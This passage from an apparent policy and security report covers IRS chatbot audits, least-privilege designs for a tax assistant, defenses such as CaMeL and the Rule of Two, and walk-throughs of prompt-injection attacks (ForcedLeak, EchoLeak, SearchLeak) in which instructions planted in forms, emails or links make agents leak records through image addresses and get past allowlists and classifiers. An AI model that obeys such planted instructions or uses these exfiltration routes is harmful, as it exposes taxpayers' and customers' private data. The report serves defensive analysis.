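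This error also makes it harder to confirm a fix. After the IRS limited employees to one chat at a time, its reports for September to November 2025 still showed some employees apparently working on up to 11 at once. The limit may be working, but the reports can't confirm it. Trying to open a second chat would be a more direct test.

Bad statistics are also a security problem, because an agency needs to know what normal use looks like to notice an attack. A sudden rise in overlapping chats might indicate a fault or an intruder, but nobody would investigate it on a system whose statistics already showed 603 of them. The damage is limited because TIGTA's auditors could still read the transcripts, as could an investigator who already suspected a particular leak.

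The IRS had no performance measures for the chat applications, even though it made live chat permanent in June 2025 and spent about $7.2 million on chatbots and live chat over two fiscal years. Its evidence of success was weak. In 2022, Guillot reported that 42 percent of the chatbot's interactions ended without a handover to an employee. He said that "in theory" those users got what they needed, but that some had probably given up.

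A survey could have helped distinguish satisfied users from those who gave up. The chatbot asked people whether its information had been helpful, then told them that the IRS was collecting their responses to improve the service. But IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. If an attack had made the chatbot give strange answers, users might have complained in the survey, and nobody would have seen their complaints.

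TIGTA made nine recommendations about accuracy, data and supervision, and the IRS agreed to all of them. The audit tested the quality of the service, not whether the chatbot or the live chat would withstand a determined attacker. It also does not describe any attack tests by the IRS, but the IRS may have run some and had good reasons to keep the results private.

### Gaps in the inventory and the workforce

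A red team can't test an agency's AI systems until someone has identified them. The IRS listed 10 AI uses in August 2022, 126 in June 2025 and 225 by December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. Some of the early growth came from finding older systems the agency had failed to list. The IRS could withhold 65 of the 126 from public reporting as sensitive or as research, which could leave fewer than half visible to outsiders.

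GAO's auditors found at least one problem with the information in each of 62 entries in the internal inventory. More than a quarter of all the uses had no stated benefit. One entry combined a tool for translating computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code, though the two operate independently. IRS officials justified this by saying that developers use both in the same work. A security test would need different attacks for each, because a chatbot takes questions from its users and a translation tool may not.

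Other systems were missing altogether. The IRS had not listed the AI that ID.me, a private company, uses to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials responsible for the contract said they had not known that ID.me used AI. The agency also left out several tools that its criminal investigators use to gather information online. It has started adding entries for ID.me, and the investigators planned to submit seven more uses of AI. But an IRS procurement official said the agency had not examined thousands of contracting documents, which may reveal others.

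The IRS lost many of the people who might have filled these gaps. The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, and the team that oversees AI governance lost over three-quarters of its staff. In early 2025, that team stopped checking the quality of inventory entries because it had too few people. The chief technology officer's AI group had half its staff left by May 2025, and the office paused or suspended its support for 10 of 11 projects.

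GAO found that the IRS had neither identified the AI skills it needed nor made a plan to close the gaps. The agency agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and updated its AI policy in February 2026. The headline of Heckman (2026), *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, suggests that the agency's ambitions for AI have grown. GAO did not count security testers, so its figures don't show how many people at the IRS could red-team an agent. But they suggest that a team preparing such a test would be less likely to find someone who knows the system well.

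### A chatbot behind the IRS login

The next step for the public chatbots is to connect them to taxpayer accounts. *Chatbot and Live Chat Technology* (2025), a set of recommendations published with the agency's replies, proposes a chatbot that people would sign in to with their IRS credentials. The IRS marked the proposal as adopted. It said, without giving a date, that it was adding ID.me sign-in, which would let its chatbots read "relevant taxpayer specific information and perform selected updates".

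An IRS privacy assessment describes a chatbot connected to the systems for audits and for the Automated Underreporter program, which looks for income missing from tax returns. When a taxpayer signs in, the sign-in service passes along the person's Social Security number. The chatbot then requests data from the account system and gives an answer specific to that account. It is unclear from the assessment whether taxpayers can use this yet. In its replies to the 2025 recommendations, the IRS said that a feature for the underreporter program that requires sign-in was still in development.

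The risk will depend on what determines the software's requests for data. If the answers stay scripted, the software can look up the same few fields each time, always for the person who signed in. If the IRS uses an LLM with the same connection, the model's output may help determine what the software requests. The agency has not said which kind of chatbot it will use for the "selected updates", and the choice matters most where the chatbot can change something.

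Two other changes the IRS adopted would affect testing. Its current chatbots do not carry context through a session, but future ones should. This will spare users repeating themselves, but it will let an attacker build up to a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages. The IRS has also bought a single platform that can host all its chatbots. The IRS could fix a flaw in the platform once for all of them, but until then every chatbot on it might be exposed.

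The login to the IRS's mobile app already protects a lot of personal information. Users can check refunds, make payments, and view balances, notices and transcripts, according to FedScoop's *IRS launches new mobile app for individual tax services*. The article mentions no chatbot in the app. People would want to ask a chatbot about the same things, but an open conversation would give an attacker far more ways to try to extract this information than the app's fixed screens do.

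Section 6103, the tax code's ban on unauthorized disclosure, applies however the information gets out. TIGTA notes that before IRS employees disclose anything, they must verify both a person's identity and their authority to receive the information. MyCity's chatbot did harm by getting the rules wrong, but the worst failure for an IRS assistant with access to accounts would be an unlawful disclosure. It could give a correct balance to the wrong person, and an ordinary accuracy test would mark that reply as correct.

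Checking what a user is allowed to see is harder than checking who they are. The underreporter chatbot's assessment covers people with power of attorney as well as taxpayers, so an accountant could sign in under their own name and ask about a client. The accountant may have permission to discuss the client's 2024 return but not the client's 2025 return or anything about the client's husband. A tester would need fake accounts for all three people, and would have to log in as the accountant with valid credentials and then ask for each return.

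## How data permissions decide what a jailbreak can cost

A jailbreak changes what a model tries to do, but the software that runs the model's tools still applies its own rules to every request. If that software never releases a neighbor's tax return, an attacker who spends an hour manipulating the model still won't get it. An agency's data-access permissions, which set what the software lets the assistant read or change, therefore limit the worst possible outcome, while guardrails affect only how often an attacker achieves it.

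### The confused deputy

Engineers ran into this problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the engineers had given it permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

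The customer was not allowed to access that file, but the compiler was, and it had no way to indicate whose permission it was using. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. The term now covers any software that can be made to use its wide access for someone who lacks it.

Hardy couldn't find a faulty line in the code that wrote the debugging notes. The code had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. They tried to patch the rules for opening files, and the last version he wrote down needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". His preferred fix was a capability, a token that both identifies one file and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one.

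An LLM with a powerful login is a confused deputy that an attacker can also persuade. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and would rely mainly on safeguards that don't use an LLM.

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents, written with the National Security Agency and agencies in four other countries. The guidance includes a confused-deputy scenario and warns that an agent with too many privileges can make a single compromise more damaging, according to TechInformed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder may take. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, which Tymshare's operating system could not do.

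### One tax assistant, three designs

Suppose a tax agency builds an assistant and considers three ways to connect it to data. The model, its instructions and its guardrail are the same in all three.

In the public-pages design, the assistant can search the agency's website and nothing else.

In the own-record design, the taxpayer signs in, and the agency's server keeps track of who they are. The model can call a tool that returns the balance for a given tax year. The tool has no field for a name or taxpayer number, because the server gets the taxpayer's identity from the authenticated session. A jailbroken model can therefore request the taxpayer's balance for every year since 1990, but it can't request another person's. This is close to Hardy's capability, since the session both identifies the record and authorizes access to it.

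In the service-account design, the tool accepts any taxpayer number and runs under a service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than a person. This account can read every record, and the model's instructions tell it to look up only the person who is signed in. An agency might choose this design because one tool can then serve taxpayers, accountants and staff. In a demonstration, it would look the same as the own-record design. But only that instruction protects other people's records, and an attacker can add text to the same input that contains it.

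A simple formula gives the expected damage from direct jailbreaks:

**expected records exposed = attempts × success rate × records reachable per success**

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts, 1 percent of them succeed, and the server returns at most 50 records per success. The service-account design then exposes up to 5,000 records (10,000 × 0.01 × 50). The true number may be lower because two successes can return the same record.

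| Design | What a successful jailbreak can read | Other people's records exposed at a 1% success rate | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages | Public pages and the system prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Own record | The user's own record | 0 | 0 |
| Service account | Up to 50 records | Up to 5,000 | Up to 500 |

A guardrail ten times better brings the total down to 500, but each of those 500 could still be an unlawful disclosure under section 6103, and attackers can cancel the gain by making 100,000 attempts. In the own-record design, the last term of the formula is zero for everyone except the user, so an attacker sees only their own balance even if every attempt succeeds.

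The cap of 50 records is itself a permission. If the agency lowers it to one, the service-account design exposes at most 100 records at the original success rate, a bigger reduction than the better guardrail achieved. The cap is also easier to verify, because an engineer can read the code that enforces it, whereas a success rate is an estimate that may change when someone invents a new attack.

Without a cap, even an excellent guardrail can leave a large expected loss. Suppose the service account can reach a million records, one successful attack returns them all, and only one attempt in a million succeeds. A team that ran 1,000 test attacks would almost certainly see none of them work. But 10,000 real attempts would have about a 1 percent chance of exposing every record. The expected loss would be 10,000 records, twice that of the weaker guardrail with the cap.

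The formula counts all records equally, although some contain far more than others. Least privilege therefore has to limit which fields a tool returns as well as whose records it can access. A tool that answers "Where is my refund?" needs to return only a status and a date. If it sends the model the whole tax return, the model's input also contains the names of the taxpayer's children and employer, which someone might extract with a later message.

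The zero for the own-record design also holds only if the tool is the only route to the data. America.gov, for example, may reuse a stored answer to an identical prompt, which is harmless for public information. But if an assistant with account access did the same, and two taxpayers both typed "How much do I owe?", the second could receive the first one's balance without any attack. Error logs and search indexes built from old letters can leak data in similar ways.

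To close those routes, an agency has to know where its records are. GAO's *Security of Taxpayer Information* (2023) found that the IRS had left seven tax processing systems out of its inventory of systems that store taxpayer information. The IRS later sent documents to show progress, but GAO still found systems missing or incompletely described. Those findings are a few years old and concern ordinary databases, but an engineer would need that inventory to give an assistant narrow access.

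### What the own-record design leaves open

A planted instruction can act inside the victim's own session. Suppose a fraudster mails out fake tax notices like the one in the America.gov example, and a taxpayer uploads one to an assistant while signed in. Hidden text in the file instructs the model to look up the taxpayer's income and put it in a link to the fraudster's site. The lookup runs under the taxpayer's own login, so it passes every permission check.

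The same formula applies, except that an attempt is now a session in which a victim supplies the planted text. If the fraudster sends 100,000 notices, 2 percent of recipients upload them and the instruction works one time in ten, the fraudster gets 200 people's records. That is far fewer than 5,000, and the fraudster spends much more on postage. But the access logs would show only 200 people looking at their own accounts, so the agency might take longer to notice.

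If the assistant can also change accounts, an attacker can do harm without exposing any records. A planted instruction could make the assistant replace the bank account that receives a refund, and the taxpayer would lose several thousand dollars.

Users may also seek improper changes to their own accounts. Someone who owes $20,000 could try to talk the assistant into a payment plan of one dollar a month. Restricting the assistant to the user's own record doesn't prevent this, because the account is theirs. The server has to check the proposed plan against the same limits it would apply to a web form, and reject a plan that breaks them even if the model submitted it. The IRS will need such checks for each of the "selected updates" it wants its signed-in chatbots to perform.

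### Reading, writing and sending

An agency can grant permissions to read, write and send separately, and the danger depends heavily on which of them it combines. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned that data theft becomes possible when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and the agent may then fetch the data and send it out.

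Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers reported this kind of flaw. Vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave rather than by making the model harder to fool. He distrusts guardrail products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

An assistant can leak data even without an email tool. A link that the user clicks can carry data in its address, and so can an image that the chat window loads automatically. If the agency does need email, controlling only whether the assistant can send it isn't enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that where a system permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. For the assistant that reads the fake notice, the agency could block every link and image that doesn't point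 to its own website. The model might still follow the fraudster's instructions, but the income figure would appear only on the taxpayer's screen.

In a direct jailbreak, the attacker's own message is the untrusted content, and the chatbot's reply carries the data out. The service-account design therefore has all three parts of the trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) as soon as it can search records, even if it has no email tool and accepts no uploads. In the own-record design, the reply goes to someone entitled to read it.

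Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft to the changes an agent can make. It advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person should at least approve its actions. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the inclusion of state changes because his trifecta covered only data theft.

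A signed-in tax assistant that accepts uploads and makes changes has all three. The agency could remove any one of them:

| What the agency restricts | What the assistant still does | What the taxpayer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Changing and sending | Explains an uploaded notice using the taxpayer's record | Must confirm every change on a separate page |
| Untrusted input | Shows the record and sets up payment plans | Can't upload notices in the same session |
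| Private data | Explains an uploaded notice in general terms | Gets no answers about their own account |

Restricting changes probably burdens the taxpayer least. But Meta warns that people may confirm a warning without reading it. If the model writes the confirmation, a planted instruction can also influence the wording, so ordinary code should produce the page and show the old and new bank accounts side by side.

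Meta also allows an agent to move from one pair of properties to another partway through a session. In its example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it enters internal systems. A tax assistant could similarly look up public guidance first and open the taxpayer's record only after the server has switched off everything that can send data out.

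Willison later objected on Hacker News, posting as simonw, that Meta's diagram of the Rule of Two marked untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as "safe", although that pair can do harm without any private data. He is right. An agent that reads anonymous tips and opens investigations could waste months of a tax agency's staff time without access to a single tax return. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

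### Designs that restrict where data can go

The Rule of Two removes a whole ability from a session. A more precise approach lets the agent keep all its abilities but restricts which data can reach which tool. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Willison, who had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, thought CaMeL deserved attention.

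CaMeL separates planning from reading untrusted text, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values from it, such as an amount or a date, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

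Suppose a taxpayer asks the assistant to read a notice and pay the amount due. The privileged model writes a two-step plan to extract the amount and then pay it. Text hidden in the notice can't add a third step that emails the taxpayer's income to someone, because the privileged model has already written the plan and never sees the notice. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return a fraudster's bank account as the payee. The tag would show that the account number came from the notice, and a suitable policy would block the payment.

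*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much of the protection comes from each part, using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs and attacks for testing agents. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so separating the planner from the reader is generally enough to stop it. Stopping the other 47 depends on the tags and policies.

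Those policies also block a lot of legitimate work. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policy checks on, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 banking runs, about half as many as without the checks. They attribute the drop to strict rules that made many tasks impossible. If a user asks an agent to follow a file's instructions and pay someone, a policy against acting on untrusted text has to block the payment.

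*AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed under a third of ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defenses on five models and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but lost the most usefulness on four of the models. Less rigid systems, such as Progent and ROPE, lost much less. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request, while ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested another way of enforcing permissions, called APC, and found a moderate loss of usefulness. No attacks succeeded against either APC or Progent in that comparison.

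| System | Effect on ordinary tasks | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policy checks | Completed 37.5% of banking runs | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Completed 30% of tasks | *AgentSys* |
| DRIFT, which restricts tool calls and uses an LLM to look for conflicting instructions | Lost 18 to 25 percentage points on two models | Ma and colleagues |
| APC, in interactive mode | Lost 8.6 percentage points | *Bounded Agents* |
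| Progent and ROPE | Lost at most 7 percentage points | Ma and colleagues |

These results need some discounting, because most of the people who measured CaMeL were presenting a competing system. Ma also co-wrote ROPE. The setup matters too, because CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any tool's output and so needs a description of the output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found these descriptions necessary for reasonable performance and called them a modest, one-time addition. A tax agency with a dozen tools could write them in a few days, and might then get better results than a benchmark full of unfamiliar tasks suggests.

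CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with one model and 105 with another, at least ten times as long as with no defense. A taxpayer using a chat window would probably give up before then, though an employee waiting for a case summary might not mind. Computing costs vary widely between designs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reported a total of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for Fides, a related system, on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer, with up to five tries at each.

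Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL that lets a plan explicitly approve the use of a particular untrusted value. It kept roughly twice as much usefulness as CaMeL with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both successes came from one task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No control on data flow can distinguish that attack from the user's request, because the user asked for whatever the file contained. A tax agency already knows what the taxpayer owes, so its server can compare the amount in the notice with the account and refuse the payment if they differ.

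Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a secret can determine whether the policy blocks an action, so an attacker who can make the program retry may learn the secret one piece at a time. An agency that adopts such a system should therefore still limit which records the system can reach.

### Do tight permissions make an assistant useless?

David C recommends that when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. According to The Record, the proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Hardy had similar trouble at Tymshare, where every new restriction on opening files broke some legitimate program. If the rule always takes away that much capability, agencies will either ignore it or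 build assistants nobody wants.

Most of the objection does not apply to an assistant that serves taxpayers. People want to know what they owe, where their refund is, what a notice means and whether they can pay in installments. An assistant with the own-record design can answer all of these questions. One with the service-account design can read millions more records but may not lawfully show them to the user, so the extra access has almost no value for this purpose. The IRS's voice bot already limits callers to a short list of functions, each for their own account.

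Accountants are harder to serve because they need their clients' records. The server can still restrict the assistant to the clients and tax years that each accountant's authorization covers. But if an accountant has 200 clients, the assistant can reach the records of 200 people, so a stolen password or a planted instruction can expose more data than it would with an ordinary taxpayer. The agency could reduce this risk by making the accountant choose one client at the start of each session, which would add a few clicks.

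The objection is strongest for agents that help staff, such as the one in the IRS's fraud-case pilot. If that agent's privileges drop to those of the suspected fraudster whose reply it is reading, it can't see why the agency flagged the return or build much of a case.

The agency can recover much of the lost usefulness by dividing the work, roughly as CaMeL does. A model with no access to records reads the taxpayer's reply and fills in a fixed form with the employer, amounts and dates the taxpayer claims. Ordinary code then compares the form with the agency's data and lists the differences for an employee. An instruction planted in the reply could make the model enter a false amount, but the fraudster could have written a false amount in the reply anyway. The instruction could not make the list omit a mismatch between two employers' figures, because no model takes part in the comparison.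 An employee still has to read the reply, because the form has no place for some information, such as a taxpayer's explanation that a fire destroyed her receipts.

Some investigations won't fit a form. An agent that looks for fraud rings needs to search many people's returns, often before anyone knows which ones matter. An agency could keep letters and other free text away from that agent and give it no way to send or change anything, but the agent would then miss any clues in that text. If investigators decide they need those clues, they accept a risk that no current guardrail removes, and a person should check the agent's work before anyone acts on it.

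Narrow permissions also take more work to build, because engineers need to write a separate tool for each task instead of connecting one service account with broad access. To find out whether the broad access is worth having, an agency can run a few hundred real questions from its call logs through both designs in a test system with fake records. It can then look at the questions that only the service-account design answered and count how many of those answers the user had a right to see.

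## Planted instructions that reached private records: Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025, two security firms showed that an outsider could steal private records through Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot without logging in to either product. The outsider only had to plant instructions in a web form or an email and wait for an employee to ask the assistant a question. Governments and companies both buy these products, and each product had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

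### ForcedLeak in Agentforce

Salesforce is best known for its customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep records of customers and sales enquiries. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website. Whatever a visitor types there goes into the CRM as a "lead", a record of a possible customer, and an employee can then ask an Agentforce agent about it.

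Noma Security, an Israeli startup, found that the form could carry instructions to the agent. It reported the flaw to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, and named it ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), an outsider plants instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asks the agent to deal with the new lead, the agent also follows the planted instructions, which tell it to look up sensitive information about leads and put what it finds in the web address of an image. Loading the image sends that address, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

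Salesforce defended against the last step by letting its pages load material only from an approved list of domains. But one listed domain's registration had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Noma said the theft "would have been impossible" without a way around the list, Martin (2025) reported in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*.

The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm that could do, not whether anyone has exploited it.

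| Link in the chain | What would have broken it | Reported change by Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants instructions in the form | Short fields with a fixed format, and a filter for text that looks like instructions | None |
| The agent reads the form and follows them | A separate model, with no tools, to read free text | None |
| The agent looks up other people's records | Permission to open only the lead that the employee asked about | None |
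| The reply carries data out in an image address | A block on links and images that point outside the company | Agents can send output only to addresses on a trusted list |
| The approved list includes a lapsed domain | Regular checks of who owns each domain | Salesforce took back the domain |

A narrower search permission would have been the most reliable protection. If the agent could open only the lead that the employee had asked about, the planted instructions would have sent the attacker only their own form. Screening the form, which Noma recommended, is much weaker because people who fill in a contact form need to write in their own words, and an attacker can rephrase. Noma chose the description field because its high length limit left room for complex instructions, so a shorter field would have made the attack harder, though probably not impossible.

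Salesforce began enforcing the trusted list for its agents on September 8, and Noma published its findings on September 25. In an alert to customers, Salesforce said that the list protects data "after a successful prompt injection". This means an agent might still follow a stranger's instructions, but it would have one less way to send out what it found. The list also doesn't remove instructions already planted in the CRM, so Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries.

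The list makes agents less useful unless someone maintains it. Agents can't link to another company's documentation, for example, until an administrator adds the domain, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. The Agentforce Coworker product removes web addresses by default, and Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* shows administrators how to add exceptions, using Google Docs as the example. An agency that adds exceptions should check who owns each domain and what strangers can do there.

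### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an LLM assistant that answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files, Teams chats and internal websites. Only people inside the organization can use it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when it answers a question.

Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, built an attack on this basis called EchoLeak. Aim Labs head Itay Ravia (2025) described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sends an email with planted instructions. If Copilot retrieves the email, the model follows the instructions, takes the most sensitive information from its input and puts it in the address of an image.

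The employee's browser loads the image automatically, so the researchers call the attack "zero-click". An earlier version used a link that the employee had to click. The employee still has to ask Copilot something, but the researchers wrote the email so that Copilot's searches on many everyday subjects would find it.

The attack got past all four of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as if they were meant for a human reader. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed links written in some formats. The chat page could load images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch an outside address on request. Copilot was supposed to name its sources, but the email told it not to cite the message.

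Salesforce could solve its domain problem by buying the domain back. Microsoft already owned the Teams domain, so checking who owned it would not have revealed a problem.

EchoLeak could take anything in the input that Copilot's software had assembled for the conversation, including the chat history, the retrieved documents and the names of the user and organization. That was less than the employee could open. An attacker might have received details of a fraud investigation if the employee had asked about it, but very little if the question was about the holiday schedule.

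Copilot searched with the employee's own permissions, not through a service account, but the person who wrote the email had no permissions at all. The attack Ravia describes is in effect Hardy's confused deputy. It would have failed under David C's rule that an assistant's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text.

Aim has given two different answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security says on its *EchoLeak* page that organizations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Microsoft may have added this setting with its fix, since Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, mention that the patches reportedly added options of this kind. An office that deals mainly with the public would lose much of Copilot's value by turning the setting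 on.

Reddy and Gujral, both at George Washington University, also considered which defenses might have stopped the attack. They write that it "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet their table lists using only internal sources by default among the measures that fail to stop the zero-click theft. The claim in the text is more convincing, because a model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives. A note on the table refers to "our tests", but the two ran no experiments, so the table's ticks and crosses are informed opinion. They are right to favor strict limits on which addresses the chat window can contact, since such limits work even after an attacker has manipulated the model's output.

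Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Aim rated its severity at 9.3, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it "in the wild", meaning outside research. Keeping a flaw quiet until the fix is ready is normal practice, but it meant that for about four months Copilot's customers were exposed to a flaw they could not have known to look for.

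Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in AI. Willison described it as an extended variant of a known attack. Both descriptions can be true, because Aim made the known attack work without a click.

### Similar leaks in 2026

Salesforce's trusted list covered web addresses, but in April 2026 researchers at Capsule Security disclosed an attack on Agentforce that sent the data out by email. Like ForcedLeak, the attack began with a public lead form that accepted any text from people who had not signed in, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Outsiders could apparently still get in this way seven months after the ForcedLeak fix.

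Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reported that Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and would by default require a person to confirm any email action by an agent. The confirmation step is the more useful change because it applies to every planted instruction that makes the agent send an email, however the attacker words it. But it works only if employees read the message before they approve it.

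Capsule found a related flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Text in a SharePoint form could make a connected agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-21520, on January 15, 2026, about seven weeks after Capsule reported it. Claw Times said the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, but that claim is second-hand. An agency that uses Copilot Studio should therefore test its own agents instead of relying on the patch or the Claw Times report.

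*SearchLeak* (June 2026), by another security firm, Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot's search. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot treats text in the link as a prompt. The attack could expose emails, meeting details, files and one-time sign-in codes. A fresh code could help an attacker enter a system that Copilot can't read. According to The Next Web, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and ordinary link filters were unlikely to catch the attack because the link's address was Microsoft's own.

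SearchLeak may also defeat some designs that work against planted emails and forms. CaMeL, for example, trusts the user's request, and SearchLeak delivers the attacker's text as that request. An agency could require the employee to press a button before Copilot runs a prompt from a link.

These flaws were in commercial products, not in assistants an agency had built for itself, but at least one government body passed on a warning. Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, issued *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) two days after Varonis published its findings.

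### How strong the evidence is

The technical claims are fairly well supported, because Microsoft and Salesforce accepted them and changed their products. The evidence of actual harm is much weaker. Security firms staged these attacks themselves, and they benefit when worried customers buy their products. Aim's page on EchoLeak, for instance, recommends Aim's own guardrail. On October 30, 2025, more than seven weeks after Salesforce enforced its trusted list, Varonis was still calling ForcedLeak "actively exploitable" in certain environments.

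*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, gives a more independent view. Its writer instinctively distrusts security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but found one by Zenity Labs "sobering". Zenity had emailed planted instructions to a Copilot Studio agent and received customer data in the reply. The agent was a replica of one built by the consulting firm McKinsey, so the test exposed a weakness in the design without affecting McKinsey's real customers.

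Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Salesforce's public statement on ForcedLeak did not say whether anyone had used the flaw. The lapsed domain was still for sale when Noma found it, which suggests that no attacker was using it to receive stolen data at the time. However, SecurityWeek judged that a ForcedLeak attack had a significant chance of going undetected, because the data would have gone to a domain that Salesforce trusted.

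Lists of AI incidents can make such findings look like breaches. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) calls Capsule's two discoveries "incidents", although it describes vulnerabilities that researchers found and vendors patched. An agency that estimates its risk by counting entries in such a list will count researchers' demonstrations along with actual thefts.

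Neither ForcedLeak nor EchoLeak is evidence that the IRS or any other agency lost data. The IRS announced its use of Agentforce in November 2025, after the ForcedLeak fix, and a tax agency may have no reason to enable a form for sales leads. But the IRS receives text from strangers in other ways, including the replies that the agent in its fraud-case pilot would read.

### What a chatbot-only red team would have missed

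In both ForcedLeak and EchoLeak, the attacker was an outsider with no access to the assistant's chat window. A red team that only typed hostile messages into that window would have been testing what a malicious employee could do.

Noma started by chatting with Agentforce and found that it would answer general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce data. A team testing only the chatbot could have found this too, and might have reported it as a minor failure to stay on topic. Noma took it as a sign that the agent's limits were loose, and went on to examine the form fields, the questions employees were likely to ask and the list of approved domains, which included a lapsed domain that Noma would not have found by trying more prompts.

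Reading the assistant's answers would not have been enough either. Reddy and Gujral note that an EchoLeak victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. A tester watching the browser's network traffic would have seen the request for that image carrying the stolen text.

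## How often attacks on AI agents succeed in controlled tests

Researchers proved that the ForcedLeak and EchoLeak attacks could work, but not how often similar attempts would succeed against other assistants. An agency needs that rate to estimate how many records are at risk. The estimate for the imaginary tax assistant used an invented rate of 1 percent. In published tests, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal under stated conditions) ranges from about 0.01 percent to 100 percent. Differences in test design account for much of that range.

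### Old attacks and new ones

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark behind much of this work. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each test pairs a user's job with an attacker's goal planted in the data. In one bank test, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. Pairing each of the 97 jobs with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 tests.

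Ordinary code then checks whether the money moved. The designers decided against an LLM judge because a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

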